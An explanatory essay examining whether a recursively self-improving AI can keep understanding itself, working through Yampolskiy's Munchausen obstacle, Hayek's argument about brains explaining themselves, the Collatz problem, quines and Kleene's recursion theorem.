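# Can a Self-Modifying AI Fully Understand Itself as It Grows More Complex?

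## What it means for a system to understand itself

A self-modifying system can change its own program, its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) or its supporting code. Suppose such a system rewrites itself into a slightly better version, and each new version does the same up to version 1,000. Does version 1,000 understand itself as well as version 1 understood itself?

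After a thousand rounds of self-modification, an AI would have more intelligence with which to understand itself, but it would also be more complicated. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) thought the added complexity might outweigh the added intelligence, so that a system able to analyse itself completely at the start could lose that ability by improving. He called this the Munchausen obstacle. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "improve", "itself" and "understand" mean, and all three are harder to define than they seem.

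### Three levels of self-modification

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes modification, improvement and recursive improvement. Plain modification changes how code looks without making it work better. Virus writers use it to evade detection software, and developers use it to protect programs from reverse engineering. A program can therefore become much harder to read without getting better at anything.

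Ordinary improvement makes a system better at its task without changing its basic method, and the gains tend to run out. Yampolskiy gives the example of a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Applied to its own source code, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

Recursive self-improvement also makes the system better at making further improvements. Such a system could replace its whole algorithm several times, and each new version would be better than the last at designing the next. Buying more memory doesn't count under this definition, but engineering a faster kind of memory would. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

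Yampolskiy points out in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* that recursive self-improvement is a kind of self-improvement, which is a kind of self-modification. "Self-modifying" is therefore the broadest of the three terms, and it applies to a system whether or not the changes help.

In practice, the hard distinction to draw is between ordinary and recursive improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes them by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) divides improvement slightly differently, into local improvement (the system revises its behaviour within one episode and keeps nothing), persistent adaptation (it carries the change into later work) and recursive development (it changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future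 changes). A higher benchmark score isn't enough to determine which of these has happened. A coding agent that rewrites its own control code and then scores better has adapted, but it may still produce changes the same way it did before.

By that standard, most of what exists today is ordinary improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) places nearly all current language models and agents at Yampolskiy's middle level and finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the top one. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. It says "We are not there yet", although by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it merged.

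The Anthropic case also shows that self-improvement need not happen within a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the improvement loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. Yampolskiy called such arrangements indirect. They complicate the question about version 1,000, because if a whole laboratory does the improving, it's unclear whose self-understanding the question is about.

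### What "itself" covers

Even for a single AI agent, the boundary of the system has to be defined. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the weights of the underlying model and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and the control logic that determines what runs when. It defines self-improvement as an update that uses the agent's past configurations and a signal the agent generated by running to make a lasting change to $\theta$ or $\Sigma$.

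Scaffold changes consist of text and code, and Ren and colleagues observe that they stay explicit and open to inspection. Changes to the weights are hard to discern in a very large table of numbers. So a system that edits only its prompts and tools leaves a record that it could, in principle, read, unlike a system that retrains itself.

The training process that produced the weights may or may not count as part of the system, and the choice affects how hard self-understanding is. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Engineers understand that code and teach it to students. The trained network has millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect them all, nobody feels they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog. Self-understanding therefore looks easy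 if "itself" means the training code, but if it means the trained weights, human experts with complete access have mostly failed at the equivalent task. Zhang and colleagues take the more demanding view that a bare language model that modifies itself completely would need an adequate description of its parameters and of the mechanisms that execute them, though not necessarily a copy of every weight.

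After enough rounds of recursive improvement, little or none of a system's original source code may be left, and Yampolskiy wondered what "self" could still refer to. He avoided this problem by treating the process as recursive *source-code* improvement, in which a system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. On that reading, the successor (the version that results from a modification) is a new object, so whether version 1,000 understands itself is a separate question from whether version 999 understood what it was about to build.

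### Four senses of "understand"

People who disagree about whether a system can understand itself often have different abilities in mind. At least four are worth keeping separate:

- Holding a full description: the system has a text from which its program could be rebuilt exactly.
- Self-prediction: the system works out what it will output before, or without, producing the output in the ordinary way.
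- Proving properties: the system derives, from its description, that it always does a certain thing or never does.
- Having a usable explanation: the system has an account shorter than the full description that still answers questions about how it behaves and why.

A very small program can show how these differ. It takes a positive whole number and stops if the number is 1. Otherwise, it halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, the program passes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 and stops at 1 after eight steps. Starting from 27, it needs 111 steps, according to Scientific American. The Collatz conjecture, which dates from the 1930s, is that the program stops for every positive starting number.

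The recursion theorem guarantees that the program can have a stored copy of its own text, which gives it a perfect description of itself in a few lines. Predicting its behavior is harder, because no known formula gives the exact number of steps for an arbitrary starting number, so in practice the program has to be run. Proving that it always stops is harder still. *Mathematics may not yet be ready for such problems* (Sinclair-Banks, 2026) reports that by May 2025 computer searches had confirmed that every starting number up to $2^{71}$, or about two billion trillion, reaches 1, but this doesn't prove that the program always stops. In September 2026 ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, still listed the full conjecture as open.

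Yet there is a decent explanation for why the numbers tend to come down. Elsenhans (2026) reports that a start $n$ typically takes about $\log n / \log(2/\sqrt{3})$ steps, and simple arithmetic shows why. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so a halving always follows, and the two operations can be counted as one step. Each step then multiplies the number by roughly 3/2 or by 1/2. If both happen equally often, the number is multiplied by $\sqrt{3}/2$ per step on average, and dividing the logarithms gives the formula. For a start near $10^{20}$ it predicts about 320 steps. For 27 it predicts 23, but the true count, with steps counted the same way, is 70. The explanation therefore accounts for roughly how fast the numbers tend to fall, but it can be wrong by a factor of three in a particular case.

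A proof can also exist without an explanation. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes a dense 166-page proof that mathematicians believe is correct but have so far had great difficulty learning anything from. Similarly, a system might have a valid proof that it never deletes a user's files but be unable to give a reason shorter than the proof.

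How often a full description can be compressed into an explanation is an open question, and probably the most important one for version 1,000. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a network with broad, human-level abilities will be even harder to compress than a Go program, because most of what it has learned is detail about a complicated world (their example is what people know about balloons). If that's right, the shortest explanation of a system tends to get longer as the system becomes more capable, and a more intelligent reader doesn't make it shorter. They allow that a superhuman AI might understand a network that humans can't.

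One recent experiment gives some reason for hope, because an AI system in it understood a network it could not have built. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a small network that plays the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. OpenAI's model Astra had written the network's weights. The researchers gave two AI agents, one running Astra and the other Claude Opus 5.5, the network's weights and architecture and the rules of the game, and asked them to translate the network into Python code. The agents could analyse the weights but could not run the network or simulate the game. Both translated it, and neither found any connection to the bricks, because the network ignores them. A usable explanation makes such facts clear, while they are hard to see in a table of weights. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cannot yet write a strong Breakout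 network itself, also translated Astra's, and its code matched the network in every game state.

However, Astra's network was unusually easy to interpret. Only 4% of its weights are set, mostly to large values. In a network that learned the game by trial and error, nearly all the weights are set, and their median size is 0.08. A successor that an AI designs by hand might resemble Astra's network, but most neural networks today are trained.

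Some of the four abilities are also harder to keep than others as the system rewrites itself. A new version can copy its own code as easily as the old one could, but it needs new proofs. Yampolskiy notes that a proof of safety or correctness applies only to one particular source code, though he suspects that re-proving slightly modified code is easier than starting from scratch.

### Some terms from logic and computing

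Much of the theory concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, following a finite table of rules. Given enough time, a Turing machine can calculate anything an ordinary computer can, so a limit that holds for all Turing machines holds for all software.

The halting problem is the task of telling, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no universal procedure exists for it. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), any method that works for some programs will fail for others. Most everyday programs are easy cases, but the hard ones can be tiny. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* documents the effort to settle which Turing machines with six internal states and two symbols ever stop, though each machine's rule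 table has only 12 entries. One such machine, called Antihydra, was discovered in June 2024, and deciding whether it stops means solving a problem much like Collatz's.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems, from 1931, describe limits on what a formal system can prove. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a machine could apply. Any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Both limits are relative to the system. A stronger system can often prove what a weaker one can't, but it has unprovable truths of its own.

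Algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, since one line of code prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because without a pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the whole list. This is only one meaning of "complex", and it can be misleading. A program that pastes in a thousand copies of its own code becomes far longer, but its algorithmic complexity barely increases. The Collatz program has very low algorithmic complexity, but no one has proved that it always stops.

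Finally, a program differs from its state, which is whatever the machine's memory holds at a given moment. The Collatz program's text never changes, while its state, starting from 27, rises as high as 9,232 before falling to 1. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction for AI agents. They treat half-finished plans and short-term working memory as passing state, and only the weights and scaffold as part of the agent itself. The distinction matters for self-description because a program's text can be short and fixed, whereas a complete record of its state may be as large as the memory it records, and the state keeps changing while the system writes the record.

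Theorems built on these ideas hold without exception, but only for systems that fit their definitions. A proof that no universal method exists also leaves open how well a particular system might do on its own code. An informal argument like Yampolskiy's can cover systems that nobody has formalised, but it establishes only a possibility, without estimating the rate. Experiments on language models provide measurements for the models and questions tested. Observing software that rewrites itself captures the whole process, including mistakes, although so many things change at once that it is often hard to identify causes.

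## Informal arguments from Hayek to Yampolskiy

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a brain can never fully explain itself. According to Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, he first published the argument in 1943, in an essay against psychologists and philosophers who wanted to drop words like "belief" and "purpose" from the study of human action and describe only physical events. He gave the detailed version in 1952 in *The Sensory Order*, which set out a theory of how nerve cells produce a mind.

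### Hayek's classifying apparatus

In that theory, the brain is a classifying device. It responds in the same way to some stimuli and differently to others, and those patterns of response make two sounds seem alike or two colours seem different. Explanation is a more elaborate form of classification. By classifying many elements jointly, the brain builds a model that it can use to work out what would happen if one of the elements changed.

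The central premise is that a device that classifies objects must be more complex than any of them. If that is true, nothing can fully explain an object as complex as itself, so a human brain can't fully explain a human brain. A more complex brain might, but it couldn't fully explain itself, and so on.

Hayek accepted that people can know something about how their brains work, but he distinguished between explaining a principle and explaining the details of a case. Most people know roughly how clockwork turns a pair of hands at constant speed, but even someone who can build a clock can't tell beforehand exactly how fast it will run. Similarly, physicists may have a complete theory of how waves form and still never predict the shape of a wave at a particular place on the ocean. The two kinds of explanation differ in degree, because a more complicated model fits fewer cases but fits them more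 closely. The obstacles to predicting ocean waves are practical, and better methods may reduce them, but Hayek thought a brain could never explain itself in detail.

An explanation of the principle is usable, and it can hold even when some details are wrong. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, reports that the neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster considered Hayek's knowledge of neural processes sketchy but thought the general model held up. Hayek ruled out a more detailed explanation, one that could predict what the brain will do in particular circumstances.

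Hayek proves the premise with a counting argument. Suppose a machine sorts objects by $n$ yes-or-no properties. It takes $n$ answers to describe one object, so he gives the object a complexity of $n$. But the machine has to respond differently to each of the $2^n$ combinations of answers, so its complexity is $2^n$. With ten properties, the object has a complexity of 10 and the machine 1,024.

But Hayek measures the complexity of the object by how many properties it has, and that of the machine by how many kinds of object it can tell apart. A kitchen scale that weighs up to five kilograms in one-gram steps can give 5,000 different readings, while anything placed on it has only one weight. By Hayek's count the scale is far more complex than whatever it weighs, yet it can weigh another scale of the same model, because that scale also has only one weight.

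Hayek could fairly reply that knowing a scale's weight is hardly a full explanation of the scale, but counting doesn't rule out a fuller explanation either. Suppose a brain has $N$ parts, each on or off. It has $2^N$ possible states, and so does another brain of the same design, so the first brain has exactly enough states to respond differently to each state of the second. It would have none left for doing anything else with the result, which may be a serious problem. But that is an argument about memory, and it depends on whether a model can be smaller than the thing it represents.

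One of Hayek's own examples suggests that it often can. He imagines a calculating machine whose largest displayable number is 999,999,999, and points out that it can't display the number of different calculations it can perform. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999 alone. Counting the pairs for every possible total gives exactly 500,000,000 squared, or 250 quadrillion, which has 18 digits and won't fit on a nine-digit display. But 500,000,000 does fit, and a display with room for a small "2" beside it could show the whole answer. The limit comes from the machine's notation and has little to do with its complexity.

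Gorazda (2013), in *Granice wyjaśnienia naukowego Część II*, broadly accepts Hayek's reasoning but stresses that it rests on very strong assumptions. The calculator example reveals one of them, that a model needs a separate element for every distinction it covers. Without that assumption, the premise may still be true of some devices, but Hayek hasn't shown that it's true of all of them.

Hayek later compared his argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which could make it seem more rigorous than it is. Lewis finds no such comparison before 1962, almost twenty years after the argument first appeared, and thinks it unlikely that Hayek got the idea from Gödel. Van Den Hauwe concludes that the connection is an analogy or a metaphor (*Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, 2011). Gödel's proof therefore does not repair the counting argument.

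### The Munchausen obstacle

Early writers on self-improving machines were more optimistic than Hayek. Yampolskiy quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who in 1966 expected a rapid evolution to begin once a machine "improves both itself and its model of itself". He also quotes John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. Minsky assumed that a machine and its self-model would improve together, which Yampolskiy doubts.

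His doubts take up one paragraph in a list of reasons why recursive self-improvement might be impossible. The paragraph's several claims are not all consistent with each other.

The first is that the minimum complexity a system needs to begin recursive self-improvement may be greater than the complexity it can understand. In that case, any system simple enough to understand itself would be too simple to improve itself recursively.

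The second claim is that the intelligence needed for self-understanding may grow exponentially with complexity, so a system that could at first analyze itself completely might lose that ability. Yampolskiy named the obstacle after Baron Munchausen, the fictional nobleman who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He uses the word "may" in both claims and doesn't derive the exponential growth. Later in the paper, he lists the relationship between a system's intelligence and the minimum size of its source code as an open question.

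These two claims describe different situations. If the first is true of every possible design, no recursively self-improving system ever understands itself completely, so none can lose that understanding. The second requires a system that understands itself completely and improves anyway.

The second claim also doesn't depend on exponential growth, only on whether the intelligence a system needs to understand itself grows faster than the intelligence it has. Suppose a system of complexity $c$ has intelligence $100c$ and needs $c^2$ to understand itself, in some common unit. It understands itself until $c$ reaches 100, then falls increasingly far behind, although $c^2$ grows much more slowly than an exponential. If both the intelligence it needs and the intelligence it has grew exponentially, and the latter grew at least as fast, it would never fall behind. Nobody has measured either curve,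 and it isn't clear what the common unit would be.

It matters whether improvement adds complexity. Yampolskiy mostly assumes that it does, and at one point writes of "a more capable and so a more complex system". But in the same paper he predicts that if intelligence has an upper limit, the most advanced systems will try to run faster by shrinking their source code, until they find the smallest program with that level of ability. Version 1,000 could then be shorter than version 500, though it might still be harder to understand, since short programs can be very obscure.

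The remaining claims are about simulation and memory. The system may be computationally irreducible, which means that nothing predicts its output faster than running it. A complete self-model would also take up all of the system's memory and would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, without end. These claims apply to version 1 just as much as to version 1,000. If they are right, no system ever starts out capable of complete self-analysis, so the paragraph's second claim does not apply to any system. The paragraph is consistent only if "complete self-analysis" means something less than a full running simulation, such as the ability to explain what each part of the code is for.

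### Squirrels, DNA and perpetual motion

Yampolskiy gives two examples from nature. A squirrel lacks the mental capacity to understand how a squirrel's brain works. Human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

The squirrel example shows that a brain can be complicated enough to run a squirrel without being able to understand a squirrel's brain. It is weak evidence for the Munchausen obstacle, though, because squirrels don't understand clockwork either. They seem to fail because they lack general reasoning and language, not because their own brains are especially hard to understand. Comparing species also gives evidence against the second claim, since human brains are more complex than squirrel brains and humans know much more about their own brains than squirrels do about theirs. Self-understanding could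 still decline at some level of complexity beyond the human one, but this comparison gives no sign of it.

The DNA example is better because it involves creatures who are good at understanding things. It shows that one can have a full description of something and still have no usable explanation of it. But someone who reads the human genome isn't reading the program that runs in the brain. DNA resembles a neural network's training code more than its finished weights, since it is a fairly short text that needs years of growth and experience to produce a working brain. Yampolskiy acknowledges this when he mentions the complicating effect of the learning environment.

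She also has few ways to experiment on it. Biologists can't pause a person, make a thousand copies, change one gene in each and compare the results within hours. Software can do something close to this with its own code. Yampolskiy himself notes elsewhere in the paper that an AI can copy itself instantly, edit its source code quickly and inspect its own low-level parts. Humans' failure so far to understand DNA is therefore a poor guide to what a self-modifying program could learn about itself.

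He also compares self-improvement to perpetual motion. If intelligence is a computational resource, like time and memory, perhaps a system can't produce additional intelligence, just as a machine can't produce energy from nothing. A great deal of evidence supports the conservation of energy, but nobody has found a similar law for intelligence, and computational resources don't behave as if one existed. A better algorithm can do the same work in less time and memory on the same computer.

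The comparison would also rule out too much. A conservation law for intelligence would presumably forbid small gains as well as large ones, yet Yampolskiy calls ordinary self-improving software, such as his supercompiler, common and well understood. And a perpetual motion machine has to be isolated, while an AI system draws electricity, receives data and can run experiments.

### The proof by contradiction

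The same paper contains what looks like a much stronger argument, a short proof that intentional recursive self-improvement is impossible. It goes roughly as follows. Suppose a program that can't solve a certain problem modifies its own source code, and the result can solve it. The modification could count as part of the program's own solution process, so the program was capable of solving the problem all along. This contradicts the starting assumption, so no program can make itself able to solve a problem that it couldn't solve before. Yampolskiy's informal summary is that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as that agent.

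The proof uses "capable" in two senses, and an example makes the shift easier to see. Gorazda quotes a calculation about a salesman who wants the shortest route through 20 cities. There are 2,432,902,008,176,640,000 possible orders, and a computer that checked a million of them per second would need 77,000 years. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 avoids checking them all by storing and reusing the best route through each subset of cities. It takes about $n^2 2^n$ steps for $n$ cities, so 20 cities take roughly 400 million steps, or seven minutes at the same speed.

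A program could solve the problem by checking every order and also have a routine for discovering better methods. We can call a program capable if its present code finds the shortest route within a day. The original program isn't capable, but after a week of searching it discovers the 1962 method and rewrites itself to use it, which makes the new version capable. These two claims don't contradict each other because they describe different code.

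Yampolskiy gets a contradiction by counting the rewriting as part of the old program's solution. "Capable" then means able to reach the answer by any route, including by becoming a different program. A program that isn't capable in this broad sense can't make itself able to solve the problem, but this is true by definition. It doesn't rule out self-improvement, since a program can be capable in the broad sense while its present code fails. The proof has to start with the narrow sense, in which the present code can solve the problem, to be about improvement at all, but it needs the broad sense to reach the contradiction.

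Even the broad sense gives no contradiction once there is a time limit. The search took a week, so the old program couldn't have found the first route within a day by any means, including rewriting itself. The new version finds each later route in seven minutes. Without a time limit, the old program could already solve the problem by running for 77,000 years, and in that sense it had nothing to improve. For real systems, much of what people mean by becoming more intelligent is solving problems within the time available.

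The proof is partly right. If a program receives no outside input, its starting code determines everything it will ever do, including all of its rewrites. In that sense its successors contain nothing new, and Yampolskiy mentions a related argument that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. But this restriction has little bearing on speed, and it doesn't apply to a system that learns from the world.

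### Decisions that a system cannot explain

Yampolskiy (2019) argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Most of the paper is about explaining decisions to people, but he added that the problem persists when a system analyses itself, because it "may not understand how it is making a particular decision".

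His main example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 contributed too.

This is often a real dilemma, but not always. Suppose the network adds up points and approves anyone whose total is above zero. The applicant's debts and recent defaults contribute −10 points, and the other 98 facts together could contribute at most +6. Then "she was refused because of her debts and defaults, and nothing else in her application could have changed that" is short, comprehensible and completely accurate. It leaves out how the network uses the other 98 facts, but they made no difference to this decision. Networks with many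 layers are harder to analyse than a sum of points, so such explanations may be rare or hard to find. Showing that would require studying particular networks, because a general argument about accuracy can't establish it.

Yampolskiy also has a mathematical argument. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the complete model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, so he treats explanation as lossless compression (shortening a file so that the original can be recovered exactly). No method can losslessly shorten every file, because there are $2^N$ strings of $N$ binary digits but only $2^N - 1$ shorter strings, counting the empty one. At least two files would have to share a compressed version. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the model itself.

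The counting is correct, but it applies to the set of all possible strings, most of which are random noise. An AI system's decisions aren't a random sample from that set. People compress program files every day, which works because code is full of patterns. The argument also requires an explanation to be a full description, from which one could reconstruct the whole combination of model and data, although explaining the mortgage decision took far less.

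A third argument in the paper uses the number of states a mind can be in. A human mind has finitely many, so there must be minds with so many more states that no human could fully understand them. This argument does not rule out full self-understanding, because a system that studies itself has as many states as the mind it is trying to understand. It does apply if version 999 tries to understand a much larger version 1,000 in every detail before building it.

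Two years later, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed dozens of limits on AI in *Impossibility Results in AI* and marked unexplainability as not proven. They note that the argument for it treats an explanation as a proof and leaves open what accuracy is measured against. They also observe that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the entire computation that led to it. Software can in principle record that computation, but people can't record what their neurons do, which weakens Yampolskiy's suggestion that every complex intelligence will explain itself the way humans do. He cites experiments in which split-brain patients made up reasons for their actions afterwards. A program with a complete log wouldn't have to make up reasons, although the log might be far too long for it to learn anything from.

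### The limited self-awareness theorem

The same survey contains a new result directly about self-knowledge. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue, in what they call a proof sketch, that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of.

They define awareness of a process as observing it and modelling it predictively, and they add that the model is simpler than the process. Then they make six assumptions:

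1. The agent has limited computing resources.
2. Every process uses some of them.
3. There is a minimum amount that any process must use.
4. Information takes time to travel.
5. Awareness of a process can lag behind the process only by a limited time.
6. A diagram with an arrow from each aware process to the process it observes gives a faithful picture of what is aware of what.

The proof first shows that no process can be aware of itself. If it were, the awareness would be part of the process, so the process would also have to be aware of its awareness, and aware of that, and so on forever. Since each level uses at least the minimum amount of resources, the agent would run out. The proof then turns to the diagram. If some process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process and the theorem holds. If every process has an arrow pointing to it, the proof treats a connected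 group of processes as one larger process. By the first step, this larger process can't be aware of itself, so the agent is unaware of it.

The first step is doubtful, because it doesn't fit the definition of awareness. The Unix program *top* lists the processes running on a computer, including *top* itself and its own use of memory and processor time. A programmer could add a line of code that forecasts the program's processor use from its average over the last minute. The program would then observe itself and predict its own behaviour with a model much simpler than itself. This doesn't lead to an infinite series, because a simplified model can account for the resources that monitoring uses without representing each level of monitoring separately. The regress arises only if self-awareness has to be complete in every detail, which the definition doesn't require.

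If one accepts the first step anyway, the easy half of the second step holds. Suppose a system has finitely many processes, some of which monitor others, and no chain of monitoring loops back on itself. Each chain must then start with a process that nothing monitors. This is the old question of who guards the guards, and it constrains how a self-monitoring system can be built.

The other half applies only if there are loops, for example if A and B monitor each other. The agent is then aware of each process individually and misses only the pair considered as a single thing, which seems a much less worrying gap. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether loops are possible, and they suspect that loops might lead to paradoxes in advanced agents.

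Even a rigorous version of the theorem would do little to show whether self-understanding declines. It implies that every agent, however simple or advanced, has at least one unobserved process, but it gives no reason to expect more of them in version 1,000 than in version 1. The fifth assumption also limits the theorem to awareness of processes while they run or shortly afterwards, so it doesn't cover a system that saves a copy of its code and studies it for a year.

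### How much understanding does improvement need?

Yampolskiy presented the Munchausen obstacle as a reason recursive self-improvement might fail. A natural reply is that a system can improve without understanding itself completely. It can change one part, test the result and keep the change if it helps. Evolution produced human brains in roughly this way without understanding anything, and engineers train neural networks whose weights they can't interpret.

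Hayek's book can be used to argue either side. He thought it impossible to fully explain even one mental process without explaining the whole mind, because each process gets its character from its relations to all the others. If AI systems are like that, trying to understand them one part at a time won't work very well. Conventional software is deliberately built from parts that can be understood separately. A programmer can replace a sorting routine without knowing anything about the rest of the program, as long as the new routine also returns a sorted list. Training doesn't guarantee that a neural network will have such separate parts, so how far Hayek's point applies depends on how the system is built.

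Although Hayek insisted that minds can't explain themselves in detail, he also thought that knowing the principle on which the brain works might be enough to build a machine that reproduces the brain's action and predicts what it will do. He compared this to building a calculating machine whose answers the builder doesn't know in advance. He therefore allowed that a mind might build something with abilities the mind itself lacks.

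Yampolskiy also concedes that some forms of self-improvement don't require complete self-knowledge. One kind of system he describes would search through all programs up to a certain length for one that is provably better. This needs very little insight, but he notes that it isn't computationally feasible. Another kind would engineer a replacement and test it, which requires some scientific competence.

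His best answer to the reply is that the testing is hard. A change may make a system better at chess and worse at poker, and something must decide whether that is an improvement. To measure progress in general intelligence, the system would need tests for abilities above its own level, and in 2015 he considered that problem unsolved. He credits the AI researcher Hugo de Garis with the point that a system can use its higher-level parts to judge changes to the lower-level ones, but has nothing above the top level to judge changes made there. Small undetected errors may also build up from version to version, and a formal reasoner has trouble proving that a successor as strong as itself is sound.

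This problem is more serious for some tasks than others. A system can find out whether a new sorting routine is faster by timing it, and it can check a mathematical proof without knowing how anyone found it. Testing whether a successor gives wiser advice is much harder. A system with partial self-understanding could therefore be wrong about whether it has improved, though these difficulties don't show that it must stop improving.

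Another idea of his bears on whether the system would lose its self-understanding along the way. In the 2019 paper Yampolskiy recalls a measure of complexity that he had proposed earlier, the minimum intelligence someone needs to understand or develop an algorithm. He adds that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it. If that is always true, the Munchausen obstacle can't occur. Let $I(v)$ be the intelligence of version $v$, $D(v)$ the intelligence needed to develop it and $U(v)$ the intelligence needed to understand it. If version 999 developed version 1,000 and version 1,000 is at least as intelligent, then

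$$I(v_{1000}) \ge I(v_{999}) \ge D(v_{1000}) \ge U(v_{1000}).$$

Version 1,000 is therefore intelligent enough to understand itself, and the same reasoning works for every other successor.

The obstacle arises only if one of these inequalities fails, and there are two likely ways that could happen. First, creating something doesn't always take more intelligence than understanding it. It probably does for things designed by hand. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol could translate a hand-written Breakout network into code but couldn't write a strong one itself. But evolution needed no intelligence to create brains, and training a large network takes much less insight than explaining what its weights do.

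The other is that version 999 may not have developed version 1,000 in the relevant sense, but only made a small change to itself, as version 998 did before it. Each change could be easy to understand, while a thousand of them together produce a system that no version could have designed from scratch. The middle inequality then fails, even if every change was deliberate and none came from training.

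Both of these let a system improve with only partial understanding. The reply that defends recursive self-improvement against Yampolskiy's objection therefore also helps show how his prediction about self-understanding could come true. A system could avoid the problem by accepting only successors that it can explain, but it might then have to reject better ones. Yampolskiy considers a similar rule for individual decisions and advises against it, because the best decision may not be explainable.

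## Can a program contain a complete description of itself?

Yampolskiy objected that a complete self-model would fill all of a system's memory and never end, because it would have to include a model of itself. He claimed that adding a disk wouldn't help, because the disk would become part of the system, which would then have to model it too.

A program can contain a full description of its own text. One line of Python does this in 41 characters.

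### A program that prints its own text

The line is:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

When the program runs, it prints exactly that line, without reading its own file or receiving any input. Programmers call such programs quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

The part between the quotation marks is a string, which is text that Python stores without running. This string is a template for the whole line, with a gap, written `%r`, where the string itself belongs. The last part of the line, `print(c % c)`, fills the gap with a copy of the template and prints the result. Python puts quotation marks around the copy and turns `%%` into `%`. The output therefore matches the program exactly, with `c = ` first, then the template in quotation marks, then `; print(c % c)`.

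The template is 21 characters long, and two of those characters mark a gap. The program uses the template twice, once as the pattern to print and once as the text to insert in the gap. This avoids the regress that would start if the template had to contain a copy of itself. A copy would take up all 21 characters and leave no room for anything else.

This quine does nothing useful, but a small change produces a program that does something with its own text:

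```
c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))
```

The function `len` counts characters, and the program prints 51, its own length. A programmer could replace `len` with a function that searches the text for errors, or one that edits the text and saves a new version.

The change added five characters of code, but the program grew by ten because the new code has to appear both in the part that runs and in the template. Zhang and colleagues see this doubling as one reason why self-referential systems are complex and fragile. It seems a minor problem to me, and a Python program can avoid it by running the stored string as code, so that a programmer writes each new instruction only once.

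### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the same trick works for any task a computer can do. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states his second recursion theorem for Turing machines. For any machine $A$, there is a machine $R$ such that, on every input $w$,

$$R(w) = A(\langle R \rangle, w),$$

where $\langle R \rangle$ is the text of $R$, and the equation also means that one side runs forever if the other does. $A$ can be any task that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, and $R$ does that task with its own text. In the example above, $A$ counts the characters in a text and $R$ is the 51-character line.

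Kleene's proof took up two lines of a short note. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found it, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around".

Fenner's version of the proof has the same structure as the quine. Let $F$ be a program that takes the text of any program $M$ and writes a new program, which has two instructions:

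1. Run $M$ on its own text and call the output $r$.
2. Do task $A$ with $r$ and the input.

Now run $F$ on its own text, and call the program it outputs $R$. The first instruction of $R$ runs $F$ on $F$'s text and calls the output $r$. This is the same computation that produced $R$, so $r$ is the text of $R$. The second instruction then does task $A$ with that text, as the theorem requires.

$R$ contains $F$, from which it can compute $R$, so it never needs to contain a copy of itself. As Fenner points out, no machine starts with its own description on its tape. $R$ computes its description during the first part of its run.

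The construction is mechanical, so a system can repeat it each time it rewrites itself. Zhang and colleagues show that if a program edits its working code and then regenerates the stored description to match, its successor can also recover its own full text. The program can even replace the code that does the editing. It stores the new editing code as data, hands control to it, and then overwrites the old code. Version 1,000 can have a full description of itself just as version 1 did, however complicated it has become. If "understanding" means holding a full description, the Munchausen obstacle doesn't arise.

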